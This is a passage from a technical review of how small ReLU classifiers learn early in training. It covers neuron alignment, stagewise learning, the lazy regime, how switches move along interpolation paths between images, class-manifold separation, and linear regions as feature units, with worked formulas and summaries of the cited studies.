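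This is strong alignment, but the theorem's conditions are far from those of a digit classifier. Raw pixel values are never negative, so no two MNIST images can have a negative cosine similarity. The initial weights must also shrink like $\exp(-n\log n/\sqrt\mu)$. For 100 images and the best possible separation, $\mu = 1$, that factor is about $10^{-200}$. The theorem shows that alignment can finish before the loss falls, but it doesn't predict how much alignment ordinary initial weights will produce.

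### How small leads in direction become large differences in size

Pinson's experiments come closer to ordinary training. The networks had one hidden layer of 250 units and classified greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. One class contained aeroplanes and cats, and the other contained cars and birds, so no single template could separate them cleanly. Training used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one.

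| Setting | Loss at the start | Alignment | Merging aligned units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 photographs, small initial weights | Long plateau | Strong | 250 units reduce to 150, and the loss rises by 0.1% |
| 200 photographs, standard deviation 0.01 | No plateau | Weaker | Changes the loss |
| 2,000 photographs, standard deviation 0.01 | Not reported separately | Stronger than with 200 photographs at the same scale | Changes the loss |

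Pinson merged units whose full weight vectors, incoming and outgoing, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. Even in the most favourable setting, 150 different units remained, many more than the roughly two directions that Min and colleagues prove for well-separated classes.

Pinson explains the results with three principles. Mutual alignment is the turning described above. "Unlocking" means that a unit starts to grow noticeably once it is near its target direction, and doesn't have to reach it first. If $\delta$ is the remaining angle, the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights grows roughly as

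$$\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert \;\sim\; e^{\,k\tau\cos\delta},$$

where $k$ depends on the images that activate the unit. Take two units with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5. When $k\tau = 5$, the first has grown 90-fold and the second 12-fold, so a moderate lead in direction has become a sevenfold difference in size. The formula treats $\delta$ as constant, although the units are still turning, so it gives only a rough estimate.

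In the next stage, "racing", the largest units reduce the errors on the images that activate them. This shrinks the gradient for every other unit that depends on the same images, so those units slow down before they catch up. In the setting with small initial weights, a unit's angle to its target just before the loss fell predicted its final size very well, and even its angle at initialization predicted it to a large degree. The relation was looser in the other two settings but still visible.

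Groups of units can also grow at different speeds. On a toy dataset with four clusters of different brightness, the loss fell in four separate steps as four groups of units finished aligning. Pinson warns that ranking units by size at a single early checkpoint can miss those in the slow groups. A path study that looks only at large kinks can miss them too.

The standard deviation of 0.01, which Pinson calls conventional, is small for a ReLU network of this size. The usual ReLU initialization, with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, gives standard deviations of about 0.044 for the incoming weights and 0.089 for the outgoing weights. Alignment in a typically initialized classifier may therefore be weaker than in any of Pinson's three settings.

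### Recruiting units in stages

After one group of units has grown, the network may still lack the directions it needs to fit the rest of the data. Suppose all the large units have proportional incoming weights and biases. They turn on and off together, so their combined output equals that of a single unit with a suitable outgoing weight. Training can bring this effective unit close to its best possible fit, where the gradient nearly vanishes even though the loss is not at its minimum. This point is a saddle, where the loss can fall further only if a small unit with another direction starts to grow. That growth is slow at first, so the loss plateaus before dropping quickly towards the next saddle.

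In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a general explanation of why a wide network can behave like a narrow one for long stretches of training. They prove that any point where training would stop in a narrow network has counterparts in every wider network of the same type. They also prove that if one unit's incoming and outgoing weights are proportional to another's, they stay proportional under gradient flow. They measure a solution's complexity by the number of effective units it needs, which for a ReLU network means the number of kinks.

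Simulations covered six types of network, including fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, trained on small problems that needed two effective units. All six paused on a plateau at a solution that one unit could express, then moved on to a solution with two. In the ReLU networks, the weight vectors lay along one ray during the plateau and along two rays at the end.

The mathematical explanation of why the stages occur covers units whose output is a linear or quadratic function of their weights. For linear units, the order of learning depends on the data, because directions that correlate more strongly with the targets grow first. For quadratic units, the order depends on differences in the initial weights. Adding units barely changed the loss curves of linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, a simplified version of the attention layers in language models.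 The two theorems and the simulations cover ReLU networks, but the derivation of the timing does not.

In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) prove that, in one kind of ReLU network, each drop in the loss corresponds to one new unit growing from almost nothing. The proof applies when the inputs are all at right angles to one another and the loss is squared error, in the limit as the initial weights approach zero. In a test with six units and 64 inputs, the drops came at the times that an algorithm had predicted without training the network.

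In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, each effective unit consists of many proportional units, while here it consists of only one. This is probably because the inputs here are orthogonal, so units that start with different active sets move towards different sums. Images of digits overlap heavily, which should give many units similar active sets, so each effective unit seems more likely to be a group than a single unit.

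All of these derivations are for networks with one hidden layer. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that the training dynamics of ReLU networks became inconsistent when they added hidden layers, so a classifier with two or three hidden layers may not go through the same stages in every run.

### When the units barely move

A network can also learn without its hidden units changing much. In the lazy regime, each unit's weights and switches stay close to their initial values, but many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Width can produce this. With the usual ReLU initialization and $m$ hidden units, the incoming weights of a unit have a length of about $\sqrt2$ and its outgoing weight is around $\sqrt{2/m}$. Its turning rate is proportional to

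$$\frac{|a|}{r} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt m} ,$$

which is 1/8 for 64 units and 1/100 for 10,000. The output of the wide network still changes at least as fast, because more units contribute to it.

Large initial weights have a similar effect. Multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ makes the output respond about $\lambda^2$ times as fast to training but doesn't change how fast each unit turns. So for the same change in output, each unit turns roughly $1/\lambda^2$ as far, or one ninth as far when $\lambda = 3$. The initial outputs are also larger, so the errors no longer start near one half. In a toy problem with 500 units, Pinson found that increasing the initial weights steadily weakened alignment. This may partly explain why the early fall in local complexity disappeared when Humayun and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by eight.

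Town and colleagues describe the lazy regime as unrepresentative of practice. The calculation supports this for the classifiers in this kind of study, since 64 units with ordinary initial weights are too few for very lazy training. These weights are also much larger than the tiny ones that produce clean stages, so it is most reasonable to expect partial alignment without clear plateaus.

The shape of the loss curve doesn't reliably distinguish lazy training from feature learning. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights that already lay along a few shared directions, and the stages appeared without an initial plateau. When there were exactly as many directions as the task needed, the loss fell quickly and smoothly, as in lazy training, even though the network was learning features. For a ReLU network, a path measurement is more direct. In the lazy regime, the logit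 profile should change a lot while the switches hardly move.

As long as steps are small, the learning rate doesn't determine the regime, but it does affect how far training gets in one epoch. Gradient-flow time is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. With batches of 64, the first MNIST epoch has 938 steps, which gives a time of about 94 at a learning rate of 0.1 and less than 1 at 0.001. Neurons may therefore finish aligning within the first epoch in one experiment and have barely begun in another.

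Gradient flow is a poor approximation when steps are large, and a single step can move a unit so far that no training image activates it. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, trained 30 small networks to separate 4s from 7s. In seven of them, all with trainable outgoing weights and learning rates of at least 0.02, every hidden unit ended up off for every training image. On a path between any two of those images, such a network has no switches and a flat logit profile.

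Adam rescales the step for each weight, so a unit with a tiny outgoing weight moves about as far as any other. Hanin and Rolnick used Adam, as did Özkan and Hirsch, so the equations here explain their results only loosely.

### How a switch moves when the weights change

In terms of a first-layer unit's weights, the formula for the position of its switch is

$$t^* = -\,\frac{w\cdot x_0 + b}{w\cdot(x_1 - x_0)} .$$

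On the path from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the unit with weights (1, −1) and zero bias switches off at 0.5, as before. In the example above, training raised both weights by the same amount. If they reach (1.2, −0.8) with the bias still at zero, the unit switches off at $1.2/2 = 0.6$ instead, so it is on for more of the path.

Doubling the weights to (2.4, −1.6) leaves the switch at 0.6 but raises the unit's output at the start of the path from 1.2 to 2.4. Counting switches therefore doesn't detect growth in the weight norm, even though this growth accounts for most of the fall in the loss when the initial weights are small.

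The size of the kink does record it. With one hidden layer, a switch changes the slope of the output by

$$|a|\,\lVert w\rVert\,\big|u\cdot(x_1-x_0)\big| .$$

The first two factors multiply to the quantity that Pinson tracks. A unit that has grown 90-fold in this sense produces a kink 90 times as large at the same place. For a small change in the weights, the switch moves by

$$\delta t^* = -\,\frac{\delta w\cdot x^* + \delta b}{w\cdot(x_1-x_0)} ,$$

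where $x^*$ is the blend at the switch. In the example, $x^*$ is (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is −2, which gives the shift of 0.1. Substituting the update rule for one unit gives the speed of the switch during training:

$$\frac{dt^*}{d\tau} = -\,\frac{a}{w\cdot(x_1-x_0)}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i:\ \text{unit on}} e_i\,\big(x_i\cdot x^* + 1\big) .$$

The training images that overlap most with the blended image at the switch have the most effect on the switch's position. This slightly complicates the method because a blend of a 3 and an 8 doesn't closely resemble either digit but overlaps with many images of both.

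If a unit's preactivation hardly changes between the two images, the denominator is small, and a tiny change in the unit's weights can move the switch a long way. A large jump between checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the unit has learned something, so it makes sense to also report the angle through which the weight vector turned.

For the first layer, the readings are as follows:

| Change during training | Switch positions | Switch count | Kinks in the output |
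|---|---|---|---|
| A unit turns | Move | Changes only if a switch passes an end of the path | Usually change in size |
| Weights and bias grow by the same factor | Stay | Stays | Grow by that factor |
| The outgoing weight grows | Stay | Stays | Grow by the same factor |
| Several units align | Gather | Can stay the same | Combine into fewer, larger ones |
| Lazy training | Barely move | Barely changes | Change slightly, but the profile can change a lot |

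In deeper layers, a switch can also move because earlier layers have changed, even if the unit's own weights have not.

### What aligned units should look like on a path

If several units have proportional weights and biases, the scaling cancels in $t^*$ and they all switch at the same point. Their changes in slope add up there, so 40 switches may produce a single effective kink. After alignment, the switches should therefore form a few tight clusters separated by long stretches where the profile is almost straight.

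This is a prediction for paths between images. Maennel and colleagues ran the closest test, training ReLU networks on one-dimensional inputs, where a path can cover the whole input space. The kinks moved and lined up with one another while the loss stayed roughly constant, and the loss fell only afterward. In a related example, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to fit five points in a zigzag. With small initial weights, it usually learned to join the points with straight lines, which takes only three kinks. Larger initial weights produced more complicated curves.

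Switches will probably cluster less tightly on image paths. Neurons with weight vectors (1, −1) and (1.2, −0.8) switch a tenth of the path apart, even though the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A researcher would have to choose a window, such as 0.02 of the path, and add up the changes in slope inside it. Clusters can also appear without any learning, as they do at $t = 0$ on paths from the black image when the biases start at zero, so it is essential to compare the trained network with its initialization.

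Alignment should also change how the count varies between paths. Suppose each of 64 first-layer units has a 30% chance of switching on a given path. If they switch independently, the count averages about 19 and is usually within about four of that. If the same units form four perfectly aligned groups of 16, the average is still about 19, but the only possible counts are 0, 16, 32, 48 and 64. The average alone would hide this change, but a histogram over paths would show it. This prediction is easy to test because it needs no choice of window.

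Since the first target is a difference between classes, a group of aligned neurons should switch more often on paths between classes than on paths within one class. The first-layer changes in the tumour networks are in the expected direction, though those networks had more than one hidden layer and were trained with Adam.

### Switching that continues late in training

Nguyen and colleagues found that, for at least some MNIST images, activation patterns did not settle for good once the units had found their directions, as the theory of alignment might suggest they would. They trained a network with 16 hidden units to separate 3s from 5s, using 128 images of each digit, ordinary initial weights and full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.1. After 10,000 steps, it classified all the training images and 94.5% of the test images correctly.

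Over the last 150 steps, one 3 and one 5 both changed activation pattern at every step. The 3 went through 49 patterns and the 5 through 16. In a second network with fixed outgoing weights, the two displayed digits also changed pattern at every step. Most of these changes were returns to earlier patterns. During the last 1,000 steps, the 3 in the first network produced only ten patterns that had not occurred in the previous 4,000 steps, and the other three examples produced none.

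These images aren't typical, because Nguyen and colleagues picked the ones whose activation patterns had changed most often in an earlier part of training. They also ran each network only once. The result is therefore compatible with Pérez-Corral and colleagues' finding that activation patterns generally settle well before the weights do.

A toy model in the same paper suggests why the switching persists. It has three inputs, −1, 0 and 1, with 0 in a different class from the other two, and two hidden units that share a bias. Nguyen and colleagues prove that both units' kinks converge to 0 as long as training stays in the region that contains all the correct classifiers. The predicted class changes halfway between 0 and each outer input. Because the kinks are so close to the training input at 0, an ordinary training step can move them across it, turning both units on or off for that input.

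If the same happens with digits, it will affect paths that start from such an image. A unit whose boundary lies almost on the image switches near $t = 0$, and small training steps can move that switch in and out of the path. The count would then differ between neighbouring checkpoints although the unit has hardly changed. Calculating $t^*$ slightly beyond both ends of the path, say from −0.05 to 1.05, would let a researcher recognize these cases.

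## How the classes separate in the hidden layers in the first epochs

As the weight vectors in a hidden layer change direction and grow, the layer's outputs for images of the same class move closer together and its outputs for different classes move apart. In a small MNIST network trained on the full batch, this separation peaks after 30 to 40 gradient steps and then partly reverses. Interpolating between two images also shows how the layer responds between the classes, where a trained layer is often most sensitive to small changes in the input.

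### How a layer stretches a path

On a straight path, the outputs $h$ of a hidden layer trace a bent line, with a straight piece for each stretch between switches. The velocity along this line is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = J\,(x_1 - x_0), \qquad J_{ui} = \frac{\partial h_u}{\partial x_i} .$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, gives the change in each unit's output per unit of change in each pixel. In the first layer, a unit's row in $J$ contains its weights if it is on and zeros if it is off, so

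$$\text{speed}^2 = \sum_{\text{units on}} \big(w_u\cdot(x_1-x_0)\big)^2 .$$

In the earlier two-pixel example, the speed is 2 in the first quarter of the path, about 2.24 in the second quarter, and 1 in the second half. The layer therefore amplifies a small change in the image more than twice as much just before the midpoint as just after it.

The formula also shows how a first layer can stretch the middle of a path. Since each unit switches at most once, units that respond to the starting image have to stay on until after units that respond to the end image turn on. In the example, the first two units are both on between 0.25 and 0.5. If the first had turned off at 0.2 instead, the layer's output would not have changed between 0.2 and 0.25.

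A fast stretch means that the layer amplifies a difference. Whether the logits change as well depends on the later weights.

### The first separation and its reversal

In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 20 hidden units to separate even from odd digits, using 8,192 MNIST images. Most of their networks used tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, instead of ReLUs. Their "class manifold" is the set of hidden outputs for all images of one class, with each output scaled to length 1 so that only its direction matters.

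They tracked how widely each class spreads and how far apart the classes are. The spread is the gyration radius $R$. For $n$ scaled outputs $\hat h_i$ with average $m$,

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert \hat h_i - \hat h_j\rVert^2 = 1 - \lVert m\rVert^2 .$$

$R$ is zero if all the outputs point the same way, and 0.5 if half of them point 60° away from the other half. The separation $D$ is the distance between the two class averages.

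At first, both radii shrink and $D$ grows. After 30 to 40 epochs, the classes slowly spread out again and their centres move back towards each other, but the radii and $D$ don't return to their initial values. Ciceri and colleagues call this turning point the inversion.

Each epoch was one full-batch step at a learning rate of 0.2, so the inversion came at a gradient-flow time of 6 to 8. At a learning rate of 0.01, that would be 600 to 800 steps, still within the first MNIST epoch with batches of 64. At 0.001, it would take between six and nine epochs. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the learning rate determines whether the inversion happens within the first epoch.

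The number of steps before the inversion varied with the optimizer, but the training error at that point hardly did. About 800 of the 8,192 images were still misclassified. Ciceri and colleagues call these images stragglers and tested whether they cause the reversal:

- When they removed the stragglers and retrained, the reversal disappeared in all 20 runs. Removing the same number of random images had little effect.
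- With random labels, the classes moved apart slowly and there was no reversal.
- Two networks with different initial weights shared about 680 of their stragglers, compared with about 70 for random sets of the same size.

The stragglers lie unusually far from the centre of their own digit class, often near a boundary with another class. Ciceri and colleagues argue that the network has already sorted the easy images by the time of the inversion, so to reduce the loss further, training has to separate the stragglers, which makes the rest of each class less compact.

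Ciceri and colleagues also found that leaving the stragglers out of training raised the error on test images much more than leaving out the same number of random images. But when they added strong noise to the test images, leaving out the stragglers lowered the error. They argue that stragglers help the network learn the fine shape of the class boundary, which is useful only if the test images are clear enough.

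These experiments don't show that the spreading itself improves generalization. Removing hard images changes both the hidden geometry and what the network can learn about the boundary. Training on the hard images may improve generalization directly, and the wider classes may be just a side effect.

The inversion also occurs in ReLU networks. In four-layer networks, the training error at the inversion was 8.9% with ReLUs, 9.8% with tanh and 10.0% with units that passed on their preactivations unchanged. The last network is linear and has no switches, so an inversion can happen without any change in linear regions, and switch counts may not reveal it. On within-class paths between tumours, Özkan and Hirsch's counts fell throughout 600 steps without a rebound, although they used different data and networks.

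Two other limits on these findings matter for small classifiers. Ciceri and colleagues measured the first hidden layer even in deep networks, and note that layers closer to the output behave differently. The reversal disappeared when the initial weights were large enough, possibly because training had entered the lazy regime.

### Expansion near a class boundary

The radii and $D$ describe only real images. *Categorical Perception* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2020) studied what happens between those images. The title refers to an effect in human hearing, where people distinguish a "ba" from a "da" more easily than two versions of "ba" that differ by the same physical amount.

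To look for a similar effect in networks, they used paths through the latent space of an autoencoder instead of pixel blends. One path turned a 4 into a 9 over 16 images. They passed these images through a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between a layer's outputs for neighbouring images. The distance was roughly constant along the path before training, but had a clear peak at the boundary between 4 and 9 afterwards.

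They then repeated the measurement on many paths in a network with three hidden layers. They started with 4,500 pairs of digits from different classes and kept the 1,650 paths that never went through a third class and whose boundary was not too close to either end. They lined these paths up at the boundary and averaged them. All three layers had a peak at the boundary, and it was more pronounced in deeper layers. The selection left out almost two thirds of the pairs, so this result describes only digits that can turn directly into one another.

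Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also measured class separation without interpolating between inputs. They compared the distances between hidden outputs for pairs from the same class with those for pairs from different classes, and measured how little the two distributions overlapped. In a fully connected MNIST network, training increased this separation in every layer, and most in the deepest. The pattern also appeared without dropout, the random noise they usually added to the hidden outputs during training.

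They have a theoretical reason to expect expansion at the boundary. For a layer with noisy outputs, they derive a cost of the form

$$\text{cost} = \frac12\int \frac{F_{\text{cat}}(x)}{F_{\text{code}}(x)}\,p(x)\,dx ,$$

where $p(x)$ is how common an input is, $F_{\text{cat}}$ measures how sharply the class probabilities change there, and $F_{\text{code}}$ measures how sensitive the layer is to a small change in the input. Suppose $F_{\text{cat}}$ is 9 near the boundary and 1 elsewhere, both areas are equally common, and the layer has a total sensitivity of 8 to divide between them. With an equal split, the two ratios add up to $9/4 + 1/4 = 2.5$. Moving sensitivity towards the boundary, to 6 and 2, lowers the sum to 2. The fixed total is only for illustration, and an ordinary ReLU network has no noise in its outputs, so the theory makes the effect plausible without proving that training must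 produce it.

The autoencoder could also create a peak by changing the image faster in one part of the path. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, the early layers changed most where a tongue appeared, which was also where the pixels changed most. This explanation is unlikely for the path from 4 to 9 because the curve is flat before training.

Cosine distance has a further complication. Suppose a layer's outputs move along a straight line at constant speed, with no stretching at all, between two points of equal length at an angle $\theta$. Their direction still turns fastest in the middle, where the line is closest to zero. For small steps, the cosine distance is about half the squared angle, so

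$$\frac{\text{cosine distance per step at the middle}}{\text{cosine distance per step at the ends}} = \frac{1}{\cos^4(\theta/2)} .$$

For $\theta = 20°$ the distance is only 6% larger in the middle, but for 90° it is four times as large. So a peak can appear simply because training has moved the two classes apart. One can distinguish this from real stretching by also measuring the ordinary distance, or by studying paths whose class boundary is far from the middle.

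The MNIST measurements compare networks before and after training, so they don't show when the peak forms. The only intermediate checkpoints are from a two-dimensional toy problem, after 1, 4 and 20 epochs. Over those checkpoints, the layer gradually got better at distinguishing inputs on either side of the boundary.

### Simple classifiers first

Early in training, a network may separate the classes in a very simple way. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. One task was to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, which a linear classifier does with about 87% accuracy. They trained a convolutional network by plain gradient descent with batches of 64.

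Their measure is based on mutual information, the number of bits that a prediction provides about the label. With two equally common labels, a perfect prediction provides 1 bit and one that is right 87% of the time provides about 0.44. If $F$ is the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's and $Y$ the label, the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L) .$$

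The last term is the information that the network adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer.

On MNIST, $\mu$ was 79% of the network's total information when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. Two good classifiers overlap somewhat because both are usually right, so Nakkiran and colleagues also calculated the figure for a classifier with the same accuracy but random errors, and got 52%. In a fully connected ReLU network trained on artificial data, the figures were 74% and 27%.

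The network's early success therefore resembles a linear classifier's, but saying that a linear classifier explains "almost all" of it seems too strong for MNIST. About a fifth of that success was unexplained, and the margin over random errors was the smallest of the four tasks. The linear part stayed in the network as training continued, so the network added to its early solution instead of replacing it.

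Another way to study early simplicity is to ask which image statistics the network uses. *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity* proposed that networks first use averages and covariances (how pairs of pixels vary together), and only later use patterns involving more pixels at once.

The networks in that 2022 paper were trained on synthetic images that matched the real data more and more closely. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones.

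One test used images of one class edited to match the pixel statistics of another, for example aeroplanes given the averages and covariances of birds. A network that relies on those statistics should classify the edited aeroplanes as birds. On CIFAR-10, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the new class after 1,024 steps (about 2.6 epochs), compared with the 10% expected from guessing. When the edit matched only the distribution of each pixel separately, the effect peaked at about 512 steps.

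Another test used generated images that had a class's averages and covariances but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only single-pixel statistics than on images that also matched the covariances. Later in training, the networks relied less on these simple statistics, and accuracy on the generated images often fell below chance.

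These step counts don't carry over to small digit classifiers, because the main networks were large modern ones and their learning rate was still rising during the first 2,000 steps. The later decline was also very small on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Belrose and colleagues think this is because averages and covariances alone are enough to generate recognizable digits.

A classifier can rely only on low-order statistics and still be nonlinear. A linear classifier can separate classes with different averages, but separating two classes that have the same average and differ only in their covariances takes a nonlinear function.

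### The shape of an early logit profile

If the logits were exactly linear in the pixels, every logit profile on a straight path would be a straight line. The update rule for a network with one hidden layer suggests why early profiles might come close. During a short training time $\delta\tau$, the output at any input $x$ changes by

$$\delta f(x) = \frac{\delta\tau}{n}\sum_i e_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \sum_\theta \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta} ,$$

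where $\theta$ runs over all the weights and biases. The function $K$ is the tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. For one hidden layer,

$$K(x,x') = (x\cdot x' + 1)\sum_{\text{on for both}} a_j^2 \;+\; \sum_j h_j(x)\,h_j(x') .$$

Suppose that the sum of $a_j^2$ is about the same, $S$, for every pair of inputs. With equal numbers of 3s and 8s and initial errors of ±½, the first term then changes the output by

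$$\delta\tau\,\frac{S}{4}\;x\cdot(\text{average 8} - \text{average 3}) ,$$

which is a linear classifier based only on class averages. On a path, it adds a straight slope to the logit profile. The approximation isn't exact, because units enter and leave the sum at their switches, and the second term bends there too. But in a layer of 64 units with similar outgoing weights, each switch changes the sum by only a few percent.

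To test this, a researcher could take the difference $g(t)$ between the logits for 8 and 3 and measure its largest departure from a straight line, relative to its total change:

$$\frac{\max_t\big|\,g(t) - (1-t)\,g(0) - t\,g(1)\,\big|}{|g(1)-g(0)|} .$$

In the two-pixel example, the output is 0.625 above the line at the midpoint and changes by 4.25 overall, so the ratio is about 15%. At initialization, the ratio can be very large because the two ends may have almost the same output. It should fall as the network learns the linear part and may rise again as the network learns finer differences. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) found that a measure of nonlinearity in the hidden layers rose during training.

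However, a curved early profile wouldn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. They compared predictions on real images and stressed that the network's decision boundary may be very complicated. In one of their examples, the boundary was strongly nonlinear away from the training data after a few hundred steps. Their result therefore applies to the two ends of a path but not necessarily to the blends between them.

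A sudden change in probability isn't evidence of nonlinearity. If the logit difference between two classes rises linearly from −6 to 6, the probability of the second class rises from 12% to 88% in the middle third of the path.

### How fast the tangent kernel changes

The tangent kernel also provides a test for the lazy regime. If it stays constant, training is equivalent to fitting a model that is linear in the weights, with features fixed at initialization. If it changes, the network is learning new features in at least this sense.

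In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel during training in ResNet-20 and other image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network normally up to a chosen point, then replaced it with its linear approximation in the weights and continued training the approximation. Its final performance shows how useful the kernel had become by then.

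The kernel changed quickly at the start. Within three to four epochs (about 1,200 to 1,600 steps if the batch size was 128), it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. It then changed at a steady rate, and a kernel taken 15 to 45% of the way through training performed as well as the fully trained network.

Fort and colleagues also trained copies of a partly trained network with different random batches. Copies made after the first two to three epochs ended up in the same low-loss region, where blending their weights did not raise the error much. The early steps therefore largely determined which kind of solution the network reached.

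The formula for one hidden layer shows what the kernel adds to a path measurement: it changes not only when units switch, but also when some units' weights grow more than others', which can happen without any unit switching. Fort and colleagues compared kernels using a measure that ignores overall scale, so uniform growth doesn't count as a change. They also compared activation patterns at different times in training by the share of units whose state differed. In a small classifier, a large change in the kernel with little switching would suggest uneven weight growth, though neither measure identifies the new features.

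### Measuring the layer at a single image

The Jacobian can describe how a layer stretches its inputs without using a path between them. In *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, Freedman and Mulligan (2025) used it to study networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of up to 32 GeLUs, a smooth relative of ReLUs. The title refers to a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold. The theorem's construction has a hidden layer in which most units are locally constant at any given input, and which units are constant depends on the input.

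Freedman and Mulligan looked for rows of the Jacobian that were close to zero, and at its minors, the determinants of small square blocks. A 2-by-2 minor shows how much a pair of units together magnifies a small area of the input space. In the two-pixel example, the Jacobians of the first three units are

$$J(0) = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(0.4) = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(1) = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} .$$

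At the start, only one pair of units has a nonzero minor, and its size is 2. At $t=0.4$ the three minors have sizes 1, 2 and 1, and at the end only one is nonzero, with size 1. The magnification of the whole layer is the square root of the sum of the squared minors, which is 2 at the start, about 2.4 at $t=0.4$ and 1 at the end.

To measure how concentrated the minors are, Freedman and Mulligan divided the sum of their sizes by the square root of the sum of their squares. This participation ratio is 1 if only one minor is nonzero and grows as more of them contribute to the magnification. In networks with 32 units, the ratio for 3-by-3 minors was about 27 at initialization. It fell to about 16 after training on a product of three sine waves but stayed at about 27 after training on a linear function.

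During training on the sine waves, the minors became noticeably more concentrated around when the network explained half the variance in the target. This fits the idea that a network learns simple functions first, since a linear target barely changed the geometry and the nonlinear one changed it only after considerable progress. But the pattern doesn't prove that learning succeeded, because with full-batch training it was almost as strong in a network trained on random targets that it could not fit.

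Applying the full method to digits would take far more computation. A layer of 64 units with 784 inputs has about 619 million 2-by-2 minors for each image. A practical alternative is to choose directions that matter for the classes and measure

$$\frac{\lVert J(x_0)\,(x_1-x_0)\rVert}{\lVert x_1-x_0\rVert} ,$$

where $x_1$ is either another image of the same digit or an image of a different one. This is the speed of the hidden path at its start, divided by the length of the path in pixel space. Dividing again by the average for random directions removes the effect of a general growth in the weights.

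If training compresses differences within a class, the value for same-digit directions should fall relative to the value for different-digit directions. The measurement uses only real images, so it avoids the problem of overlaid digits. But it describes the layer only very close to each image, so it would miss an expansion halfway between two classes. Detecting that still requires a path between images.

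## Whether a linear region is the right unit for describing a feature

A layer's Jacobian stays constant within a linear region and usually changes at its boundary. This suggests that a region, or a group of similar regions, might carry a feature. Black and colleagues argued for this view in 2022 and called their approach the "polytope lens".

### The case for regions

Two neighbouring regions differ in the state of a single unit. If $A$ and $A'$ are their linear maps from the input to the logits and unit $u$ switches between them, the maps differ by

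$$A' - A = \pm\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_u}\,(\nabla z_u)^{\top},$$

the unit's effect on the logits times the gradient of its preactivation. Unless the unit has unusually large weights, this is a small change. Regions with similar activation patterns should therefore have similar maps on average, which is why Black and colleagues treat a group of such regions as the feature. Such a group has limits, which a direction doesn't. It can therefore account for the cougar that turned into a cheetah when they scaled up its activations.

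They also have a reason to expect boundaries between features, because a network whose features share units needs a way to stop them from interfering with each other. In one of their examples, one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each outputs 1 for anything it responds to and 0 otherwise, and a later "car" unit adds the two outputs and subtracts 1.5. A cat ear gives the car unit a preactivation of −0.5, so it stays off. A wheel gives 0.5 and turns it on. The car unit's boundary therefore separates wheels from everything else that the two earlier units respond to.

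From this they derive three predictions:

- A direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
- Training places more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
- When a researcher scales a hidden activation up or down, the predicted class tends to change where boundaries are dense.

Black and colleagues think their evidence supports the first two and only partly supports the one about scaling.

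### Boundary density in a photograph classifier

The test of the prediction about classes is the closest to an interpolation study. Black and colleagues used InceptionV1 and studied regions in the input space of a hidden layer instead of pixel space. At inception5a, a late layer, each photograph produces 40,768 activations. For pairs of photographs, they counted the units between that layer and the output whose state differed from one photograph to the other. They then divided this count, the Hamming distance, by the ordinary distance between the two sets of activations.

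In the trained network, this density was lower for same-class pairs than for different-class pairs. The gap was small but statistically significant ($p \approx 4\times10^{-46}$), and it widened in layers closer to the output. The researchers expected this because two pictures of dogs can contain quite different lines and curves, which matter in early layers, but both contain fur and a dog's face, which matter in later layers. In an untrained copy of the network, same-class pairs did not have a lower density.

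Dividing by distance removes most of the geometric effect that makes raw counts hard to compare. In the earlier example, where an untrained network was given images 53° or 66° apart, the raw counts differed by about 25%, but the densities would differ by only about 2%. The untrained copy is a weaker control than it looks, because its activations converged on nearly the same output whatever the input, possibly due to a quirk in this version of InceptionV1. A comparison with the same network early in training would be more convincing. The tumour networks provide independent support for the prediction, since their switch counts fell within classes and rose between them on the same paths.

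The difference between two endpoints does not show where the boundaries between them lie, so Black and colleagues also interpolated between the activations along arcs. At each position, they sampled 150 random nearby points to estimate the local density of boundaries. One path, starting at the earlier layer inception3a, passed through several other classes. Boundaries were densest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often, but they call the trend relatively weak.

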